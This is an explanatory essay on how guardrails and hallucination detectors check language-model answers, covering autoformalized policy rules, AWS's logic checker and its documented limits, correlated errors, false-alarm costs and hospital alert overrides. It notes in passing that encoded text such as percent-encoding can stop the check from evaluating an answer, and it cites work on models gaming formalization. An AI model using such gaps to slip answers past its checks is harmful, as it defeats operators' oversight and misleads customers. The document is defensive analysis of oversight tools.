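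In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured shared errors by having language models translate descriptions of programming tasks into SMT-LIB. When two translations of the same task were both wrong, they were logically equivalent about 25% of the time on the HumanEval+ benchmark and 10% on LiveCodeBench, a harder one.

One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Qwen3.6-Flash translated this task into a formula 30 times. Only five translations were right, and eight made the same mistake of accepting −1 for any list. Choosing the most common translation therefore selects a wrong formula, which accepts a program that returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3. The right answer is 1, counting positions from zero.

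To reduce matching errors, Dai and colleagues build two artificial languages for each task from pieces of the model's first attempts. The same content needs a differently shaped formula in each language, so the model cannot simply repeat itself. The system accepts a translation only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. This lowered the share of matching errors to 22% on the first benchmark, a small improvement, and to 6% on the second. The system accepted a translation for only 30% and 9% of tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. But many of the translations that voting accepted were wrong, because the first attempts included a correct one for only 39% and 13% of tasks.

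Amazon uses different models as translators, which should help more than asking one model three times. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. As translators become more accurate, they may therefore share more of their remaining mistakes.

Many of these mistakes are small. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists types such as a wrong connective, a reversed "if" and "then", and an omitted or invented statement. Just changing "and" to "or" in the airline's rule would give a refund to the customer who flies in five days.

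A language model cannot reliably judge whether a translation is right. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reproduced a test in which one model turned formal mathematical statements back into ordinary language and another compared them with the originals. The second model approved 97% of the translations, but a manual check found only 67% correct, so at least 30% of all the translations were wrong but approved.

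### Wrong, ambiguous and outdated rules

A solver can detect rules that conflict with each other, but not a wrong rule that is consistent with the rest. Sometimes the written policy is ambiguous about which rule is right. An and colleagues found that Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. Formalizing the policy requires choosing one reading, and the validator then proves answers correct under that reading without indicating that another was possible.

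Agreement among translators can hide such a choice. Dai and colleagues describe a task that asks whether one word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, but doesn't say what the answer should be when the first word is empty. In one of the two artificial languages, eight of ten translations gave "no" for an empty word, while in the other all ten gave "yes". Someone who saw only one set could think the answer was settled, but only the person who wrote the task could say which was intended.

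Rules also go out of date. AWS lets operators attach a numbered version of a policy model to a guardrail, and nobody can edit that version afterwards. This keeps unfinished changes away from customers, but a new refund rule has no effect until someone publishes a new version and attaches it. Until then, the guardrail approves answers based on the old rule and rejects answers based on the new one. Checking answers against records fails in the same way if the booking system has the wrong departure date.

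### Irrelevant answers and matters of judgement

Checking an answer against the facts won't catch one that is true but answers the wrong question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Similarly, a customer may ask a chatbot about "my flight", meaning the return, and get a correct explanation of the rules for the outbound flight.

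Other questions have no rule that settles them. Suppose the airline waives its conditions in cases of "exceptional hardship". The policy model can include a true-or-false variable for hardship, but its rules don't determine whether a flooded flat counts. If the customer mentions the flood in the chat, the translators decide whether it counts when they set the variable, and the solver proves the rest. The verdict then looks as certain as one based on a date, although it depends on the translators' judgement.

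### Amazon's documented limits

AWS publishes a list of what its checks do not do. Some of these limits come from how the company built the service, and others would affect any checker of this kind:

| Limit | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US English only | Engineering | The solver works on formulas, whatever language the text was in |
| No encoded text | Engineering | A program could decode the text first |
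| Source documents of at most 50,000 characters | Engineering | The operator can split a long document and merge the results |
| No streaming | Mostly method | A later sentence can change what an earlier one claims |
| Trouble with non-linear arithmetic | Partly method | No algorithm can solve every equation that multiplies unknown whole numbers |
| No off-topic detection | Method | An irrelevant claim can still follow from the rules |
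| Nothing beyond the policy's variables | Method | A solver cannot test what no formula mentions |

The arithmetic limit affects fewer policies than it may seem. A solver can easily take 40% off an unknown price because one of the two numbers is fixed, but compound interest over an unknown number of years is much harder because the unknown is an exponent. A faster solver would handle more such cases, but never all of them.

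Most of these limits leave an answer with no verdict rather than a wrong one. That is safe only if the operator's software withholds unchecked answers. AWS warns that a single encoded fragment may prevent the service from evaluating any of the submission, including the ordinary text around it. One encoding it names is percent-encoding, which is common in web addresses. A link in a chatbot's answer might therefore accidentally let a false promise of a refund past the check.

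### Errors that a model repeats

Some detectors work without rules or records by asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a sign of hallucination. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) studied which errors this approach misses. They asked four small models each question three times and counted a hallucination if none of the three answers was right. They separated the errors that a model repeated in at least two of the answers from those that changed each time. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays (the correct answer is football), but gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed "The Mission".

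Their most elaborate detector combines agreement among answers with signals from the way a model called LLaDA fills in its text. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 30% of correct answers:

| Question set | Repeated errors caught | Varying errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 85% |
| PopQA | 84% | 94% |

Part of this gap is circular, because agreement among answers both defines the two groups and serves as input to the detector. Darshan and colleagues therefore also tested signals that do not use the grouping calculation. When they measured how much the answers varied in full wording or in meaning, the gap shrank but remained for all four models on all three question sets. It also remained when the detector used only one run of LLaDA. For Dream, the other model they could test this way, the gap was statistically clear on only one of the three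 sets.

Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and question set, and the share fell considerably under a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing. Repetition also depends more on the model than on the question. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 questions that Dream also got wrong, but Dream's answers varied on 181 of them. Comparing the two models' answers would have exposed many errors that a check of LLaDA's consistency would miss.

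The recall figures come from one small model without search, so they do not predict how well a commercial guardrail works. They illustrate a weakness of checks that measure agreement, which can miss an error the model repeats. A checker with an independent source does not have this weakness. A sports database lists Noto as a footballer however often the model answers "baseball", and a package registry has no entry for an invented name even if the model repeats it ten times. But Amazon's confidence score also measures agreement, so it has the same weakness.

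### Can a program learn to detect hallucinations?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucination detection as a mathematical game. Each possible world on a list is defined by the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world and reveals its true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats. The detector can look up which statements belong to each possible world and which ones the language model produces. After each revealed statement, it guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

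They prove that the detector can succeed only if it can also work out which world the adversary picked, which is impossible for most collections of worlds. An example adapted from classical learning theory shows the difficulty. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the first n statements are true, and in one further world, all of them are true. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all statements are true.

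The adversary reveals statement 1 again and again. This fits world 1, so a successful detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats it until the detector makes the same guess, then adds statement 3, and so on. In the end the adversary reveals every statement, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated. But the detector has guessed that it did infinitely many times. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example, in which world i consists of the multiples of i, does not have this difficulty, because the smallest number revealed eventually identifies the world.)

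Detection becomes possible for every collection of worlds if the adversary must reveal every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector then only has to watch for a statement labelled false that the model produces. Any such statement eventually appears, and the detector never raises an alarm if there is none.

The game assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that all labels are correct and that the detector has unlimited computing power. It leaves out users' questions and sets no deadline. Its impossibility result is about learning the truth from true examples alone, so it does not apply to an airline that already has the refund rule and the booking. The airline also has to judge only one answer, not everything the chatbot might ever write. A complete register also supplies the false examples, because anything missing from it is false. The positive result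 guarantees little in practice, because it leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs, and "eventually" could mean after any number of bad refunds.

### Does recognising errors get easier as models improve?

Kalai and colleagues connect a model's rate of false statements with its ability to tell valid statements from errors. Their test mixes two equal parts, valid statements drawn from the training data and errors picked evenly at random. The model serves as the classifier, so a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If q is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong and V is the number of valid statements, then

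rate of false statements ≥ 2q − V/E − δ

Here δ measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training data contain them.

The factor of two arises because the classifier can fail the test in two ways. Suppose it accepts a fraction a of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates these errors with a total probability of at least a. Suppose the classifier also rejects a fraction b of the valid training statements. A calibrated model must then produce low-probability statements with a total probability of about b, and all but at most V/E of that probability falls on errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least about a + b, which is twice q because q is the average of a and b.

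A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong and the model is perfectly calibrated, the model will give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

The theorem assumes training data without errors, and it applies most directly to models after their first stage of training, when δ tends to be small. Later training can change the calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for every system. For example, a program with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or compute and reply "I don't know" to everything else. A guardrail that releases only verified answers works on the same principle.

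A low q doesn't show that a model will catch its own mistakes. The formula implies that a calibrated model that gives a wrong birthday 5% of the time can fail on at most about 3% of the test. But the errors in the test are random, whereas a guardrail has to catch the errors that the model actually writes. The model tends to give those errors a high probability, and the classifier accepts high-probability errors.

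A high q does not limit a checker that uses outside data, because q describes the model's own probabilities. For example, an airline's booking system has the right departure date even though the training data never contained it.

### How much do the rules cover?

Operators can measure coverage as the share of an answer's claims that the service translated, or as the share of the source policy's statements that the formal rules represent. AWS reports the second measure as a score from 0 to 1, along with a separate score for how accurately the rules reflect the source.

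Both measures count every claim or statement equally. Suppose an answer correctly gives the booking number, the fare, the purchase time and the departure date, then adds that the customer's situation counts as exceptional hardship. If the service translates only the first four claims, coverage is 80%, but whether the airline pays depends on the fifth. Likewise, a policy model that represents 49 of a policy's 50 statements has 98% coverage. If the missing statement is the seven-day condition, and 30% of customers' questions depend on it, the rules are adequate for at most 70% of the questions.

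Checks that covered the whole source would still pass the fake doctor's note if the school's rules didn't mention fakes. Translating a high share of the claims also doesn't show that the translations are correct.

A more useful test is to plant errors deliberately. Dai and colleagues had a language model write programs that each contained one fault, then counted how many of them each formal specification rejected. An airline could write at least one wrong answer for every statement in its refund policy and run these answers through the guardrail. Any wrong answer that passed would show that the rules don't protect the corresponding statement, and the airline could start by fixing the gaps that would cost it the most. This test still misses errors nobody thought to plant, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers the guardrail approved.

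## What do false alarms cost, and how is the balance set?

Making a guardrail stricter stops more wrong answers, but it also stops more correct ones. At its strictest setting, Amazon's logic checker rejected 85% of the correct answers on its benchmark. The harm from rejecting a correct answer depends on what the software does next. Withholding the answer leaves the customer without help. Rewriting it can make it wrong, as happened in the cardiology tests. Passing it to a clerk takes staff time. The check also delays every answer, and staff who see mostly false warnings may stop reading them, including the correct ones.

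### Warnings that people learn to ignore

Hospitals have measured this last problem in prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at one US hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

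Many of these overrides were probably sound. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had taken it after the allergy went on record. But doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it, which means they will dismiss a correct alert just as quickly.

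Other hospitals report similar figures. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so a high override rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts or the doctors were at fault. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. A single combination of two types of blood thinner caused half of those alerts.

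Fewer and better alerts may get more attention. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied clinics whose alerts had been screened to remove unimportant ones, and prescribers there accepted 40% of the alerts they received. But when reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, they considered 158 inappropriate.

Software can also make a warning harder to dismiss. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai hospital whose software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024, at three levels:

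| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The hospital presumably used different levels for different kinds of error, so the level may not explain the whole gap. Still, a note that "this answer may be inaccurate" beneath a chatbot's reply works like a reminder, and an operator can't count on anyone acting on it. If clerks act on only one correct flag in ten, a check that catches 90% of errors protects customers from 9% of them. A mandatory block avoids this problem, but nobody can overrule it when it is a false alarm.

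### Better models make the same check noisier

As the invented batch of 1,000 answers showed, a guardrail's flags are less often right when the model makes fewer errors. In the notation of the retry calculations, with e for the model's error rate, m for the share of wrong answers missed and f for the share of correct answers flagged, the share of flags that are right is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

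Take a check that catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones, and suppose a clerk spends three minutes on each flag. For every 10,000 answers:

| Model's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Clerk time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 11 minutes |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% | 36 minutes |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 170 minutes |

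The check works equally well in all three rows. Between the first row and the last, the model's errors fall by 95%, but the number of flags falls by only about a quarter. Nearly three quarters of the original flags were false alarms, and a better model does not reduce those. To keep 27% of flags correct when the error rate drops to 0.5%, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.2%. A single upgrade can cause much of this change. For example, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal benchmark was about a third of its predecessor's.

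Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, observed this effect with a detector for invented amounts of money in summaries of financial reports. They tested it on Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, before and after extra training on financial text. The extra training made the model insert memorised figures such as "USD 3.3 billion" into unrelated summaries. The detector flagged 198 of 240 summaries by one of the retrained versions and 15 of 240 by the original.

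In a hand-checked sample that included the original model and its retrained versions, 87 of the detector's 94 flags were right, a precision of 93%. But at least 14 of the 15 flags on the original model's summaries were false alarms, so precision there was less than 7%. A buyer who saw only the first result would overestimate the detector's precision on a model that rarely invents figures.

### Why detectors flag good answers

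All 14 false alarms had the same cause. The original model copied amounts correctly from real annual reports but wrote them in forms such as "$X million", which triggered the detector's pattern for invented amounts. This happened in 14 of the 40 summaries of real reports that contained amounts (35%) and in none of the 80 summaries of synthetic reports with amounts, so testing only on synthetic reports would have missed the problem.

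The hand-checked sample points to the same cause. The detector flagged seven of the 54 outputs that both human annotators considered free of invented amounts, six of them because of number format. Converting every amount to a plain number before comparing it with the source should prevent most of these false alarms, whereas a looser threshold would also let invented amounts through. A second detector, which looked for unsupported claims about trends, flagged 33 of 80 summaries by the original model, mostly for repeating phrases such as "remained stable" from the source.

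False alarms can also come from a disagreement about what counts as an error. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device. To choose a model for it, Ren gave three models the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions, under three prompts, and ran the hallucination detector Lynx-70B on the answers. Ren then used GPT-5 to review every flagged answer and classify the fault.

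Ren reports that the detector's precision was between 0.36 and 0.57, depending on the model and prompt. The paper's own counts imply higher values, from about 0.47 to 0.93, and Ren does not explain the difference. The lowest count-based value is for Gemma 4 E4B, the model Ren chose, with its original prompt. Among its flagged answers, 79 were real hallucinations and 90 were false alarms. The false alarms were only 3% of all the answers, but they outnumbered the real hallucinations because the model seldom hallucinated.

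Of the 90 false alarms, 63 were answers that left something out and 27 were refusals. Ren counted them as false alarms because neither contains invented information. A midwife might still want a warning that an answer omits a step, so the operator has to decide what a flag should mean before counting the false ones. Another 16 flags in the study arose because the guidelines contradict each other. One World Health Organization document puts the start of the active phase of labour at 4 cm of dilation and another puts it at 5 cm, so an answer that follows either one conflicts with the other.

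Ren used the detector to compare models, not as a live guardrail, and no clinician checked GPT-5's classifications. Reviewing only flagged answers also can't reveal what the detector missed. Ren had GPT-5 review 50 unflagged answers per combination to estimate the misses, but GPT-5 tended to count correct medical details as unsupported if they were absent from the three passages supplied. The estimated hallucination rate for the most verbose model was 96%, which Ren rightly disregarded.

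### Long tasks and waiting customers

False alarms add up when a guardrail checks every step of an agent's work. If each correct step has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a faultless run of 20 steps has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of getting through. The guardrail therefore stops about a third of faultless runs. To stop no more than 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

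This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent and that any flag ends the run. In practice, a faulty rule tends to flag the same kind of call every time, so fewer runs stop, but the customers who need that call never get it. An agent that receives feedback can sometimes find another way to finish. The simplest fix is to check only the steps that are hard to undo. If three of the 20 steps move money or cancel a booking, and the guardrail checks only those, it stops about 6% of error-free runs.

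A check delays correct answers as well as wrong ones. An and colleagues report that Amazon's logic check takes 5 to 15 seconds. At 10 seconds each, 10,000 checks add about 28 hours of waiting for customers. If the model errs in 2% of answers and the check catches 90% of the errors, customers wait a total of about 9 minutes for each error caught. At an error rate of 0.5%, that wait rises to 37 minutes. An agent that waited for such a check at each of 20 steps would take 100 to 300 seconds longer.

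### When should the software release an answer?

The operator can weigh the two kinds of mistake by putting a price on each. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular answer is wrong, given what the check found. Releasing the answer costs M if it is wrong, so the expected cost is pM. Flagging it costs A if it is correct, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when

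pM > (1 − p)A, which means p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs the airline $5 in staff time and a wrong promise of a refund costs it $200. The software should then flag any answer whose chance of being wrong is above the threshold of 5/205, or 2.4%.

A check can therefore be worth using even if most of its flags are false. These are the costs per 10,000 answers for the check that catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers:

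| Model's error rate | Chance of error after a flag | Cost with the check | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | $6,450 | $40,000 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | $3,490 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | $2,700 | $2,000 |

In the second row, 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, yet the check saves the airline about $6,500. In the third row, the chance of error after a flag is below 2.4%, so the airline would do better to ignore the flags. The check breaks even when the model errs on about 0.14% of answers. If the model erred on more than about 19%, even an approved answer would have more than a 2.4% chance of being wrong, so a clerk should read every answer.

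The rule works only if p is a real probability, and few guardrails supply one. Amazon's confidence score measures only agreement among translations. To turn a score into a probability, the operator has to collect answers with that score and count how many were wrong. That probability holds only for a similar mix of answers. For example, the 5.6% rate of wrong approvals on Amazon's benchmark is above the airline's threshold, but the 0.6% rate estimated for a more accurate chatbot is below it.

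The formula also assumes that a correct flag costs nothing. Counting the clerk's $5 for every flag, right or wrong, changes the threshold to A/M, or 2.5%, which makes little difference here. The assumption matters more if clerks sometimes approve wrong answers, because flagging then prevents only part of the loss.

A single threshold for a whole chatbot will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others, because the right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. With A still at $5, the threshold is 33% if a wrong answer about baggage costs $10, and 0.005% if a wrong medicine dose costs $100,000.

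The least realistic assumption is that one flag doesn't affect how staff handle the others. The drug alerts suggest that each false alarm makes the next correct one a little less likely to get attention, and a clerk with 500 flags a day can't give each three minutes. Both effects raise the cost of a false alarm above $5. The operator can find out by how much only by watching what staff do.

### Choosing a setting

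Amazon's service lets the operator choose the share of translations that must agree. AWS gives 0.9 as an example of a high threshold and 0.5 as a low one. With three translators there are few real choices, since anything above two thirds requires all three to agree and anything from just above one third up to two thirds requires two. An and colleagues tested both, as well as a version of the service that makes only one translation:

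| Setting | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| All three translations agree | 10 | 169 |
| Two of three agree | 14 | 191 |
| One translation only | 27 | 317 |

Using one translation instead of requiring all three approves 148 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones, a ratio of about nine to one. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a miss costs less than nine times as much as a false alarm. But that ratio comes from a benchmark in which a third of the answers are wrong. For a chatbot that errs in 5% of cases, the same change would approve about 82 more correct answers for each extra wrong one, which is worthwhile even at the airline's cost ratio of forty to one. So the strictest setting isn't necessarily the safe choice for a fairly accurate chatbot whose mistakes are moderately expensive.

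On these figures, requiring two of three is never the best option, however false alarms and wrong approvals are weighted, because it adds only 22 correct approvals for four wrong ones. But four is a very small number, and another test could easily reverse this result. AWS advises operators who see too many "ambiguous" verdicts to improve the variable descriptions before lowering the threshold. Better descriptions can reduce both kinds of mistake.

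When a language model does the judging, choosing the model also sets the balance. Ren compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether a medical answer met a given criterion. Treating "not met" as a flag gives these rates:

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron-253B | 55.3% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.9% | 16.0% |
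| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 29.9% |

The more failures a judge caught, the more false alarms it raised. With about 15% of the criteria unmet, roughly two thirds of Maverick's flags were correct, compared with a third of GPT-5's. At that failure rate, GPT-5 is the better choice only if a miss does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. All five models are now old, but an operator who replaces one judge with another should expect the balance between misses and false alarms to shift, even if the new judge is more capable.

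No cutoff can separate two groups whose scores overlap too much. For example, Ren tried to filter out irrelevant guideline passages by their similarity to the question. A loose cutoff kept 90% of the passages that fully answered the question, but these made up only 26% of everything it kept. The strictest cutoff raised that share to 41% but lost three quarters of the passages that fully answered the question.

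### Cheap checks first

Running the fastest check first saves time and money. If ordinary code rejects an invented booking number, which it can do almost instantly, the system can skip the 5 to 15 seconds it would take to translate the rest of that answer. A slower check can also be used to recheck only the flagged answers, as GPT-5 did in Ren's study.

Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the first check's correct flags and clears 80% of its false alarms. Together they catch 81% of errors and flag 1% of correct answers. If the model errs in 2% of answers, the share of flags that are correct rises from 27% to 62%. But at the airline's prices, the total cost per 10,000 answers rises from $6,450 to $8,090, because the second check clears 18 wrong answers that the first had caught.

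With better models, the second check saves more than it costs. At an error rate of 0.5%, it lowers the cost from $3,490 to about $2,400. At 0.1%, where the first check alone cost more than no check, the two together cost $880, compared with $2,000 for no check. These figures exclude the price of running the second check, which is usually small because it runs on only a few percent of the answers.

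### A trial without consequences

All these calculations need a miss rate and a false-alarm rate from the operator's own traffic. Operators usually get them by running the guardrail in logging mode, where it records its verdicts without changing the chatbot's answers. People then grade a sample of the answers.

Measuring precision this way takes fairly little work. If 27 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, the true share is probably between 19% and 37%. Misses are much harder to measure. With the example check and a 2% error rate, only about 0.2% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so reading 500 of them will turn up about one. Planting known errors, as in the test of how much the rules cover, gives a better estimate of the miss rate.

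Li and Liu's results show why the trial should use real documents. The operator should also repeat it after every change of model, since the share of flags that are correct can fall sharply even if the guardrail stays the same. The drawback of logging mode is that customers receive the wrong answers it records. During the trial, a person can review each action such as a refund before approving it, and the log can record whether the guardrail would have given the same result.

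### When the checker is down

If the checker fails or takes too long, the software must either release answers unchecked or withhold them all. The release rule applies here too, with the model's ordinary error rate in place of p. At the airline's threshold of 2.4%, the software should release unchecked answers if the model gets 2% of refund questions wrong and withhold them if it gets 5% wrong. An outage also makes withholding worse, because every customer turns to the same few clerks at once. A chatbot might therefore keep answering baggage questions during an outage but stop promising refunds.

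At the Shanghai hospital, when a doctor gives a reason for keeping a prescription that was flagged at the warning level and a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist has 30 seconds to object. If the pharmacist doesn't respond, the software issues the prescription. Of 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists in 2024, 295 timed out, and 221 of those went through. Pharmacists rejected about a fifth of the prescriptions they answered. At the same rate, they would have objected to about 60 of those that timed out. Anyone who sets such a time limit should count the timeouts, because an unreviewed release can look much like an approved one in the records.

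### Better rules instead of a different threshold

Correcting the rules can reduce both rejections of correct items and approvals of wrong ones, as it did in the Ryanair study of 62 items. Human review raised approval recall from 25% (11 of 44 correct items) to 45.5% (20 of 44) and eliminated the two wrong approvals. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 8.7% before the review, but two of 18 wrong items is 11.1%.

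The verdicts helped reviewers find problems. "Ambiguous" and "untranslatable" usually meant that a variable was missing or badly described, and reviewers consistently traced "impossible" to conflicting rules. Someone who knew the business had to decide some questions, such as what happens when a death in the family occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

If the gain of nine approvals per 44 correct items held for 10,000 answers, 98% of them correct, it would prevent about 2,000 false alarms and save $10,000 at $5 each. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but even a much smaller gain would justify the several hours the review took. But the reviewed rules still rejected 24 of the 44 correct items, and someone has to review the rules again whenever the policy changes.

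A better rule may also produce more flags. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital corrected the dosage rule for a nasal spray given to children. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed 85% of the flagged prescriptions for the spray. The share of all flagged prescriptions that were not issued rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. By December it had fallen to 33%, about the level expected from the earlier trend.
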